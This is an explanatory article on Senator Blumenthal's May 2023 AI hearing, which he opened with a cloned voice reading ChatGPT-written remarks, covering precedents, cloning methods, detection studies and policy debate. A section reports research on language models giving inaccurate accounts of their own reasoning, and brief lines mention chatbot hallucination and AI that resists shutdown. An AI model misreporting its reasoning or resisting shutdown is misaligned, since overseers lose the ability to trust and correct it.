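# Senator Blumenthal's AI-voiced opening statement at the May 2023 Senate hearing on AI

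## What happened at the opening of the hearing?

On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened a US Senate hearing on artificial intelligence by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had generated the voice, and the chatbot ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then told the audience that neither the voice nor the words were his, and asked them to imagine the same technique being used to deliver a more dangerous message.

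A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made using recordings of their voice. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A language model is a system that learns from text to produce likely continuations of its input, and ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on one. Blumenthal's recording used a voice clone to deliver text generated by a language model. It also fits the definition of a deepfake, even though Blumenthal himself chose to play it.

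### The setting

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held the hearing. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal introduces the session as the first in a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI" and says he wants to avoid some past mistakes, chiefly what he saw as Congress's failure to act in time on social media.

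The hearing had three witnesses. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testifying to Congress for the first time. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, was a well-known critic of current AI. In *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Marcus had joined other experts in asking OpenAI and its competitors to pause work on more powerful models for six months.

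The technology was very new to the senators. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, in November 2022, and its more capable model GPT-4 only in March. Hawley remarked that a year before "we couldn't have had this hearing", because the public had not yet heard of the technology. Relations with Altman, the main witness, were cordial. O'Brien notes that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before.

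### The clip and the reveal

Blumenthal began in his own voice. He welcomed the room, thanked Hawley and Richard Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, and explained the purpose of the series. Then he said "And now for some introductory remarks" and stopped talking. The Washington Times (2023) described him sitting still and silent while a voice like his own boomed through the room. People who could see him had a good clue that something was odd, so the illusion was mainly for those who were only listening.

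The clip has three sentences and 55 words. It opens with "Too often, we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation" and gives as examples disinformation, growing inequality and the exploitation of personal data. The voice then says that biased algorithms can entrench discrimination and that a lack of transparency can damage public trust. The clip ends with "This is not the future we want."

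Blumenthal then said that people listening from home might have thought the speech was his own, but "that voice was not mine, the words were not mine". Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing.

He had also asked ChatGPT why it picked those themes, and he read out the reply. It cited his "strong record" on consumer protection and civil rights, along with his statements on data privacy and algorithmic discrimination. "Mr. Altman, I appreciate ChatGPT's endorsement," Blumenthal said, then added in earnest that the "apparent reasoning" was impressive. The word "apparent" is apt because a language model produces an explanation of its earlier output the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe how that output came about. This reply accounts for the clip's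 mentions of privacy and bias but leaves out disinformation and transparency.

Nothing in the 55 words is about impersonation, and the same text would have suited a hearing on social media. Impersonation came up only in Blumenthal's live remarks, where he used the clip to illustrate his warning about cloned voices. He raised it in the reveal, then when he asked about a fake endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin, and again when he listed impersonation fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes among the harms of AI. By his account, the prompt concerned only how he would open the hearing, so ChatGPT may have had no information that its text would be read in a cloned voice.

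A few paragraphs later in the record, Blumenthal turned to the loss of jobs, which he called perhaps "the biggest nightmare", and introduced a line with the words "To quote ChatGPT". The official transcript then has, in quotation marks, "This is not necessarily the future that we want", followed by a sentence about the need to "maximize the good over the bad". The clip's last line does not include "necessarily", a word that softens the thought considerably, and the clip has nothing about maximizing the good. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version from the day of the hearing, gives the same words as the official transcript but without the quotation marks.

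Quotation marks can't be heard, so a transcriber decides where to put them. The simplest reading is that Blumenthal recalled the clip's last line loosely and carried on in his own words. ChatGPT may also have written a longer text of which he played only part, but neither transcript has any sign of this. The clip is the safer source for ChatGPT's words at the hearing.

### Chuckles and headlines

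The official transcript marks no laughter after the clip, though it marks some a few minutes later, when Senator Lindsey Graham declined to make an opening statement and Blumenthal said that this, at least, "was not written by AI". But congressional correspondent Claudia Grisales said on NPR, in *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it*, that the audio drew "some chuckles and smiles". BNN Bloomberg also reported chuckles at the reveal, and said all eyes turned to Altman.

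Several outlets called the clip a deepfake, a word Blumenthal had not used for it, including Fox Business in *Senator kicks off AI hearing with deepfaked opening statement* (2023) and Virtualization Review in *Deepfake Audio Kicks Off Senate Hearing on AI Oversight* (2023). The Daily Beast called the remarks "eerie" in *Senate’s AI Hearing Opens With Eerie AI-Generated Remarks* (2023). Bloomberg Law's headline, *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023), left out the voice and overstated ChatGPT's role. Blumenthal's own part of the opening statement runs to about a thousand words, so ChatGPT's share was roughly a twentieth.

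Gizmodo's *Senators Are Obsessed With Deepfaking Themselves* mocked the clip as the latest case of politicians who could not stop using chatbots to draft bills and speeches. Members of Congress had been doing this since January, but those members sat in the House and had used ChatGPT to write text, not to deepfake themselves.

Blumenthal later described the demonstration as frightening, although reports from the day describe smiles. The next day, on the television program *Morning Joe*, he told the columnist Mike Barnicle (2023) that it had been "eerie, even creepy", and he ranked it among the scarier moments in the history of Senate hearings. In July, at a later hearing in the series, he recalled that the clip "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people" (Sen. Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). He based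 this partly on conversations in Connecticut, and people who heard the clip at home may well have found it less funny than the audience in the room did. However, the only account of this fright comes from Blumenthal, who staged the demonstration.

### Was it the first?

Ailsa Chang, who hosted the NPR segment with Grisales, said the hearing was "possibly the first time" that AI-generated audio had delivered an opening statement in Congress. She was right to hedge, because whether Blumenthal was first depends on whether one means using AI to write the statement or to voice it.

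Blumenthal was clearly not the first to deliver AI-written remarks in Congress. On January 25, 2023, Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read a two-paragraph speech written by ChatGPT on the House floor, about a proposed US-Israel center for AI research. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech read in Congress, according to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story that appears on his website. He had asked ChatGPT for 100 words and had to refine the prompt several times. About a dozen colleagues were on the floor, and Auchincloss was willing to bet that none of them had noticed.

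A day later, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. ChatGPT had written it from a prompt that began "You are Congressman Ted Lieu". *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Lieu's office, reproduces both the prompt and the resolution. The resolution was 168 words long, according to Roll Call (2023).

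The closest precedent for Blumenthal's reveal that AI had written his words came on March 8, ten weeks before his hearing. Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, read a complete opening statement and then told the room that ChatGPT had written it. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), she mentioned Auchincloss's speech and claimed only that hers was "perhaps" the first at a committee hearing. She also said that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point, which was nearly true, but she had added a few phrases as she spoke. For instance, her remark that many people present were "extremely passionate" about the topic is not in the prepared text in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023).

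An artificial voice had been used in Congress before the 2023 hearing. In April 2019 the health care activist Ady Barkan, who was dying of the nerve disease ALS, testified on Medicare for All through a computer-generated voice. The Intercept (2019) described how software tracked his eye movements so that he could type. Nothing in the article suggests that the voice was a copy of a particular person's.

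Two months later, an opening statement did include a cloned voice. Representative Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, played several short examples of deepfakes while introducing a hearing on them. In one, from Bloomberg Businessweek, a journalist used an AI clone of his voice to fool his mother into thinking he had a virus. "That seems just downright cruel," Schiff said, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Schiff gave the rest of the statement himself, in his own voice.

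The closest precedent for Blumenthal's demonstration was at a House Science subcommittee hearing on online impostors on September 26, 2019. Representative Mikie Sherrill, who was presiding, announced that Representative Michael Waltz of Florida could not attend and had sent a video of his opening statement. In it, Waltz, a former Green Beret, appeared to cheer for Navy's football team against Army's. Sherrill then revealed that the video was a deepfake. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had helped make it, asked what would have happened if the fake Waltz had instead called for the president's impeachment. Nearly four years later, Blumenthal also opened with a fake statement, revealed that it was fake, and asked a "what if" question.

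The video shown in the House had a fake face but a real voice, whereas at the 2023 Senate hearing Blumenthal sat silent while a fake version of his voice played. In the House Science Committee's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), Siwei Lyu, the computer scientist who made the Waltz video, explained that his software had put Beyer's facial expressions onto Waltz's face. The sound was Beyer's own speech, unmodified.

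As far as these records show, Blumenthal was the first member to have a clone of his own voice deliver part of his opening statement. Nobody appears to have searched the full archive of hearings for an earlier case, so Chang's "possibly" is still warranted.

Others in Congress soon tried AI voices too. On July 12, 2023, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware opened a hearing on AI and copyright with "AI, AI", a song to the tune of "New York, New York" with lyrics by ChatGPT. He had the rights holders' permission, according to Sen. Coons's office (2023). His staff had also prepared a duet between Coons and Frank Sinatra, but according to the U.S. Senate transcript, he did not play it because his own voice "came out so horribly flat".

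A year later, Representative Jennifer Wexton of Virginia put voice cloning to a more serious use. She had lost the ability to speak clearly because of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease. From May 2024 she addressed the House through ordinary text-to-speech software, GPB reported, until the company ElevenLabs offered to help. Its clone of her voice drew on old recordings of her speeches and appearances, according to ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, much the same material as was used for Blumenthal's. She used it on the House floor on July 25, 2024. Sprunt (2024) called this the first use of an AI-cloned voice there, which doesn't contradict Blumenthal's claim because he played his clip in a Senate committee room.

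Wexton had sat on the subcommittee that watched the fake Waltz video in 2019. Beyer, who had supplied the voice for that video, was delighted to hear Wexton's voice again. "We don't like bad deepfakes," he told NPR, but he said this was a good one, "which is not really a fake".

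## How was the fake made, and could a listener have told?

### Two programs and few details

ChatGPT wrote the text of Blumenthal's clip, and separate voice-cloning software produced the sound. That software could have read any other text in the same voice.

Blumenthal told the hearing little about how his office made the clip. He didn't name the cloning software or say how much audio went into it, how many attempts the clip took, or whether anyone edited the text or the recording. In July 2023 he said the voice came from "floor speeches and an introduction", according to Sen. Blumenthal's office, but he didn't explain what the introduction was. Neither he nor his staff appear to have published a fuller account.

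Press reports from the time don't supply the missing details. Bloomberg Law mentioned only "a voice application". The Verge's *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI* (2023) reported that the software had trained on "hours of his speeches", but Blumenthal gave no such figure at the hearing.

The exact prompt is also unknown. Fortune (2023) put "How I would open" in quotation marks, as if Blumenthal had typed it, but in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript he only paraphrases the request. A prompt with just those words would not have identified the speaker. ChatGPT's later reply refers to "Blumenthal" and describes his record, so someone had almost certainly entered his name.

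The office of Connecticut state senator Tony Hwang gave more detail than Blumenthal's about a similar demonstration. It said his staff cloned his voice without his participation by feeding five minutes of public recordings into ElevenLabs' software, on a plan that cost $5 a month. Within half an hour, they had what they considered a realistic clone. Nothing indicates that Blumenthal's office used the same service, but the example suggests how little work such a clip takes.

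### How voice cloning works

In most cloning systems, the user supplies a reference recording of the target speaker. A neural network called an encoder converts it into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Two recordings of the same person should give more similar lists than recordings of different people. The list can be quite short, as in the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), where the encoder produces 192 numbers.

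A speech model then combines the embedding with the new text. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system in which one component turns the text into coarse units of speech. A second turns those units into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A third, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into a waveform, the signal that a loudspeaker plays. The embedding steers the output towards the target's voice, even for words the target has never spoken.

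Some systems don't use an embedding. They give the speech model the reference recording and its transcript, followed by the new text. The model then continues the recording as though the same person were still talking, much as a language model continues a piece of writing.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a speaker's voice, can also pick up other details of a recording. The *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 2,048-number embedding that captured nearly everything the developers wanted to know about a speaker, but also background noise, pauses and even the exact words in the reference recording. The speech model could come to rely on those details during training and then do badly on new text, so the developers had to transform the embedding first to get good clones.

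Blumenthal's phrase "trained on my floor speeches" could describe two methods. Strictly, training means adjusting the speech model using his recordings. But many tools leave the model unchanged and take the recording as input, which works because the model has already learned from many other speakers. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), a paper from two months after the hearing, called this second method perhaps the most striking of that year's advances. It could work with a few seconds to minutes of audio, and cheap commercial services were already selling voice cloning to the public. A Senate office could therefore have used either method.

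By 2026, some tools needed only a few seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) compared reference recordings of two, four, six and eight seconds. Listeners' ratings of how closely the clone resembled its target rose from 3.87 with two seconds to 4.02 with six, on what is normally a five-point scale, and eight seconds added almost nothing.

Longer reference recordings can make the generated speech worse. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) did best with 20 to 30 seconds, and with a full minute it got nearly half the characters in its speech wrong. It also skipped between 29% and 49% of the words when the recording had background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech.

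This makes senators easy targets. They speak at length into good microphones, usually with nobody talking over them, and the recordings are public. Blumenthal had been in the Senate for about 12 years by 2023, so a clean half minute of his voice was easy to find. ElevenLabs says it now blocks the cloning of public figures, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), but its block doesn't apply to other companies' tools.

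### Did ChatGPT know why it chose its themes?

ChatGPT explained the statement's themes by citing Blumenthal's record. Someone who knew that record but had never seen the statement being written could have given the same explanation, though it reads like a speechwriter's memory of choosing the themes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the process behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers examined the internal computations of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests this is because Claude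 learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites 1970s psychology experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Still, some such explanations can be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A model might, for example, decide whether a patient had heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Seeing the explanation improved the second model's accuracy by 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models,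 which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that models can have special access to their own workings on some tasks, but not universally or reliably.

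All of these studies used much newer models than the ChatGPT of May 2023, so they can't show whether its answer to Blumenthal was accurate. Blumenthal could easily have run a test like the one Mayne and Kang's team ran, by asking ChatGPT to write an opening statement for the same hearing for a senator with no record on privacy or civil rights, but nobody appears to have tried this. It seems quite likely that the same themes would have come back, since privacy and bias were stock topics in AI policy. If they had, Blumenthal's own record would have been a poor explanation for them.

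### Can software detect the clip?

Within about a week of the hearing, Pindrop, a company that sells voice security, ran Blumenthal's opening through its own detector. The software gives a running "liveness" score, high for a live speaker and low for a synthetic voice. Pindrop reported that the detector correctly distinguished the cloned passage from the senator's own speech in real time.

The recording suits this kind of test because the detector has to pick up a switch between a man's real voice and a clone of it. But Pindrop tested only one clip, already knew which part was fake, and was promoting its own product. It showed the scores only in a video, and its article has placeholder text under the heading "Key results".

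A detector's rate of false alarms matters as much as its ability to catch fakes. In April 2024 Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the voice company Resemble AI, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that his company's detector was 98% accurate, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). That might not be accurate enough for screening phone calls. If one call in 1,000 used a clone and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of real voices, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every clone it caught.

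### How well do people detect clones?

Pindrop also wrote that people in one of its studies could identify a deepfake with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It didn't say how many people took part or what they heard.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid ran a much better documented study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recordings each, then gave each of 604 listeners one of two tasks.

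In one task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners weren't just saying yes to everything.

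The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew there would be fakes and had heard examples beforehand. On average they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

The difference between the tasks matters because a clone can sound very much like its target but slightly mechanical, or perfectly human but not much like its target. Someone impersonating a senator needs a voice that sounds both human and like the senator. The clones in this study were better at resembling their targets than at sounding natural.

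In the study's 2024 preprint, the team thanked ElevenLabs for access to its cloning service, and Hany Farid disclosed that he had co-founded a company that develops detection techniques. He therefore has a commercial interest in the problem, though other researchers have since reported that listeners performed similarly or worse.

For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of audio each. Fifty listeners judged whether these clones and the 40 real voices were human. A second experiment with 50 listeners also included AI voices that didn't copy anyone in particular.

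| Experiment | Real voices judged real | Clones judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first clone experiment | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | 72% | 70% |

Lavan's listeners could barely tell clones from real people. On a standard measure of sensitivity, where zero means listeners can't distinguish the two, they scored 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. Their task may have been harder because the researchers had more audio for each clone and removed breaths, clicks and hesitations, which might have served as clues, from both the real and cloned recordings.

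Good clones also made people doubt real voices. When Lavan's team mixed the 40 human recordings with clones, listeners judged only 62% of the human recordings to be human. The figure was 81% for a separate group that heard the same recordings mixed with the less convincing AI voices.

Practice may not help much, at least in the short term. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 study, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them. This wasn't a repeat of the Barrington study, which nobody appears to have replicated exactly.

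Barrington's team found that clones may be easier to detect in unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The team suggests asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. That advice may stop working, because software can now convert a live speaker's voice into another voice during a call, according to a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026). A human caller could then supply the natural hesitations of unscripted speech.

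### Listeners at the hearing

Of these experiments, Barrington's same-person task is the closest match to listening to Blumenthal from home, because its listeners also had no warning and heard a real voice alongside the clone. But they didn't know the speakers, whereas some of the people following the hearing must have known Blumenthal's voice well, which could have helped them notice small differences. However, the people in the experiments were concentrating on the voices, and Barrington and colleagues expect less attentive listeners to be easier to fool.

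The choice of text probably made the clone more convincing. People expect a senator to read an opening statement from a script, so a slightly flat delivery wouldn't seem strange. The content was also the kind of thing Blumenthal might have said, whereas a fake endorsement of Putin would have made listeners suspicious however good the voice was.

Nobody measured how many people the clip fooled. Blumenthal told Mike Barnicle that with your eyes closed "you couldn't have told" that it was a clone, but this was his own impression, and he already knew the voice was fake. A proper test would have required asking listeners at home about the voice before Blumenthal revealed that it was fake, which he did as soon as the clip ended.

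The subcommittee had another chance to spot a fake voice at its April 2024 hearing. Ben Colman, the chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, had worked with Blumenthal's office to prepare three clips. According to Prithvi Iyer's unofficial *Transcript* (2024), each clip used a voice like the senator's to claim he was a diehard fan of a different baseball team: the Red Sox, the Royals or the Yankees. Colman asked the room which clips were real but collected no answers before revealing that all three were fake. Blumenthal said, "Anybody ought to know I'm not a Royals fan," but did not complain about the voice.

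## What danger did Blumenthal say it showed, and did the others agree?

Blumenthal said the clip might seem "curious or humorous", but that it "would have been really frightening" if he had asked for, and received, "an endorsement of Ukraine surrendering or Vladimir Putin's leadership". A fake endorsement in his cloned voice could have done real damage before he had time to deny it, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was in its second year and he sat on the Armed Services Committee.

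The witnesses and the other senators mostly agreed that AI could deceive people on a large scale and that people should know when they are dealing with it. But they said little about cloned voices. Licensing, one of the most discussed remedies, had almost nothing to do with voice cloning.

### Three risks in one hypothetical

In Blumenthal's question, "it" is ChatGPT, which supplied only the text. The question combines three risks: a person might ask a chatbot for a false statement and get one, a chatbot might make something up when nobody wanted a falsehood (an error known as hallucination), and separate software might put words into a real person's voice. His wording mainly suggests a deliberate request, though "what if it had provided" could also cover a chatbot that volunteers the endorsement.

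The danger in the Putin example comes almost entirely from the AI-generated voice. Anyone can write a sentence praising Putin, so a chatbot's refusal would delay a forger by about a minute, and a more accurate chatbot wouldn't help either.

Blumenthal again mixed the risk of impersonation with the risk of error when he began questioning the witnesses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that ChatGPT makes mistakes and can be "a convincing liar", and that this might be "an innocent problem" at the opening of a hearing "where a voice is impersonated". He contrasted this with wrong answers about drug interactions, which could be deadly. But the impersonation wasn't a mistake, because ChatGPT wrote the sort of statement he had asked for and the cloning software read it as intended.

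Other accounts treated the two tools as one. Bradley's *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes "an audio-cloned statement generated by ChatGPT". Johnson (2023) also wrote, in *Senator Makes Point About A.I. With Fake Audio of Himself* on the news site Newser, that ChatGPT had generated the clip.

Showing the tools together still makes sense, because a deceiver would probably use both. A language model can write in the style of the person being impersonated, produce many versions for different audiences, and answer questions during a fake phone call. Altman told Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was "one-on-one, you know, interactive disinformation". The two kinds of software used for Blumenthal's recorded clip could also produce a fake that responds to people.

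A fake endorsement of Putin would have shown the danger more directly than the bland statement Blumenthal played, but others could have cut out the fake and shared it without his explanation.

### One harm among several

Impersonation was a small part of Blumenthal's warning. He listed it with weaponized disinformation, housing discrimination and the harassment of women, then called job losses perhaps his "biggest nightmare". He returned to jobs in his first round of questions and asked Altman to name his own biggest nightmare. Altman talked about employment until Marcus pointed out that he hadn't answered. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley read out his own list of harms, which didn't include impersonation: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation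 of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections.

Blumenthal's proposed remedies were also general. He wanted transparency, with companies testing their systems, disclosing known risks and letting independent researchers examine them. He suggested scorecards and "nutrition labels" so that companies would compete on safety. He also wanted limits on use, including bans where the risk was extreme. His examples of uses that might need a ban were commercial invasions of privacy and decisions that affect people's livelihoods, and he didn't mention voice cloning. He wanted companies to be liable for harm, and he called Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, a mistake not to repeat.

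Blumenthal's proposals were more relevant to the AI-voiced clip by July, when he called at a hearing for watermarking, labeling and "disclosure when AI is being used", according to his office. But he spent much of that speech on engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and AI that resists being turned off.

Apart from the mockery on the day, the demonstration drew little published criticism. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the host, Brooke Gladstone, called it "somewhat underwhelming" but accepted that it made its point about how good AI had become. Her guest Will Oremus, a Washington Post reporter, thought the hearing as a whole had concentrated on speculative harms from very intelligent AI, at the expense of how people misuse AI and how it deceives them today. That complaint hardly applies to the clip, which showed a deception that was already cheap to produce.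 Altman also said near the end of the hearing that it had spent most of its time on current risks.

In *Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I*, a New Yorker article, Halpern (2023) took the clip more seriously and called its implications "chilling", especially for the politicians in the room. But she thought the long discussion of a possible new agency "ignored the present danger" to the next election. She proposed that OpenAI withdraw its language models until they could no longer manipulate voters or spread misinformation. That would have prevented Blumenthal from generating his text, but not from cloning his voice.

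New York magazine's *Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* (2023) cited the clip soon after remarking that politicians' understanding of technology had hardly become more sophisticated. Blumenthal repeatedly treated a cloned voice as a chatbot problem, which gives that criticism some support.

### Counterfeit people

Marcus came closest to taking up Blumenthal's theme. "What criminals are going to do here is to create counterfeit people," he said in his opening statement, and added that the consequences were hard even to envision. Near the end of the hearing, he said the philosopher Daniel Dennett had sent him a manuscript on the subject the night before. Marcus said AI systems weren't perfectly humanlike yet but could already "fool a lot of the people a lot of the time", which would help criminals and people trying to manipulate markets.

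Dennett's essay in The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), has the same date as the hearing. In an extract in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw their creation. The essay's subtitle says companies that generate fake people are committing "an immoral act of vandalism" and should be liable. Another philosopher, Schliesser (2023), called the essay "alarmist" in *Counterfeit digital persons*.

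Dennett's term "counterfeit person" means an AI that passes as human, whether or not it resembles anyone in particular. Blumenthal's clip imitated a real man, but the software behind it didn't converse with anyone or decide what to say. An AI that held a conversation in a real person's voice would be a counterfeit person and also imitate a real one, but nobody demonstrated that at the hearing.

Marcus also raised a danger that Blumenthal hadn't, that people could dismiss real evidence as fake. After describing a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article, he warned that as such cases multiply, "anybody can deny anything". A prominent lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to claim that plaintiffs had made up legitimate evidence. To use Blumenthal's example, a senator who really had praised Putin could say that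 the recording was a clone. Such a denial depends only on the public knowing that good fakes exist, so a demonstration like Blumenthal's could make the problem slightly worse.

Montgomery was mainly concerned about chatbots that don't disclose they are AI. "No person anywhere should be tricked into interacting with an AI system," she said, and she wanted consumers to be able to reach a real person if they preferred. She later said that knowing which content came from AI would be critical in dealing with misinformation.

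Altman agreed that people need to know if they are talking to an AI or looking at content that AI may have made. He said people "were really quite fooled" by Photoshopped images for a while, then learned that images might be altered. AI would be like that "but on steroids", he said, so he thought dealing with it would take regulation and public education as well as responsible companies.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people who know that any photograph may be altered may still not know which ones have been. If they learn that any voice may be faked, they may start to doubt genuine recordings, as listeners did in the experiments that mixed real voices with good clones. That would make the denials Marcus described more believable.

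Altman also said that OpenAI's models refuse some requests and that the company monitors how people use them, so it could detect someone generating many misleading tweets even if each tweet looked acceptable. A single fake speech wouldn't stand out in that way. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also prohibited political campaign material, but Halpern noted that OpenAI's stated response to a violation was that it "may ask you to make necessary changes", often after the harm was done.

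Altman stressed that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that people had a lot of control over it. They could edit its output or ask for another version, and he thought they shared responsibility for the results with the company. This describes Blumenthal's clip well, since Blumenthal chose the request, the voice and the occasion. But a user's control is less reassuring when the user is trying to deceive people.

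### What the senators had tried

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said generative AI "can impersonate loved ones", the kind of impersonation ordinary families are most likely to encounter. He listed this alongside false information, self-destructive behavior and elections, then turned to how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. Nobody returned to the point about loved ones.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee treated the matter as one of ownership and wanted people to "own their virtual you", by which she mainly meant their personal data. But she also asked Altman to commit not to train models on musicians' songs, or use "their voices and their likenesses", without consent. This was the closest anyone came to proposing a right over one's own voice. Altman said that people "totally deserve control" over how others use their likenesses, but he didn't make the commitment. Much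 of his answer was about Jukebox, OpenAI's experimental music generator, which he described as a little-used research release.

Two senators reported their own experiments. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, including where voters should go instead. The output directed voters to "1234 Elm Street", a made-up address. This hallucination could have misled voters without a malicious user or a cloned voice.

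Mazie Hirono of Hawaii described two imitations her staff had made with AI. One made her favorite band, BTS, appear to sing another artist's song, and she said it sounded "really genuine" although neither artist was involved. The other was a speech about the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision on abortion in her "kind of voice", by which she seems to have meant her style. It was so good that she joked about not needing her staff. Blumenthal's opening statement had imitated both his sound and his style, while each of Hirono's examples imitated only one of these.

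Hirono then asked Altman what counted as a harmful request. He named violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content. She raised a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had gone viral, and false statements attributed to "any one of us", which she suspected might not count as harmful by his standard. The endorsement of Putin that Blumenthal had imagined would be one of those statements.

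### Would the remedies reach a cloned voice?

Altman responded to Hirono's example by saying that generated images should be clearly labeled in all contexts. She pointed out that this didn't require "an entire licensing scheme". He agreed, and said he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today".

That concession put Blumenthal's clip outside Altman's main proposal. Altman wanted an agency to license models above some threshold, based on the computing power used to train them or, preferably, on what they can do. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A cloning tool supplies a familiar voice, but its user has to work out how to persuade people with it. Altman also wanted to spare startups, researchers and open-source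 projects the heaviest rules, although he acknowledged that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He compared small, freely available models to pirate radio, recalling an illegal station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He argued that licensing the biggest companies does nothing about such models, and cited the surge in fake audio and video as an example of what they make possible. Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that restricting AI to licensed companies only benefits those already in the market.

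Marcus's proposal had a similar gap. He wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a company releases a system to 100 million people, but a voice-cloning service with far fewer customers could still do plenty of damage. The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published later in 2023 might have covered cloning tools. According to Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy*, it would have required companies to register before developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" or models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. Voice cloning isn't general-purpose, so it would have been covered only if it counted as high-risk.

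Disclosure was far more popular. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) observed that nearly all the lawmakers and witnesses wanted more of it. It would help with companies' chatbots, political advertisements and other cases where the person responsible intends to obey the law. Blumenthal's clip stopped deceiving listeners once he disclosed that it was AI-generated, but someone prepared to commit fraud is unlikely to label a recording.

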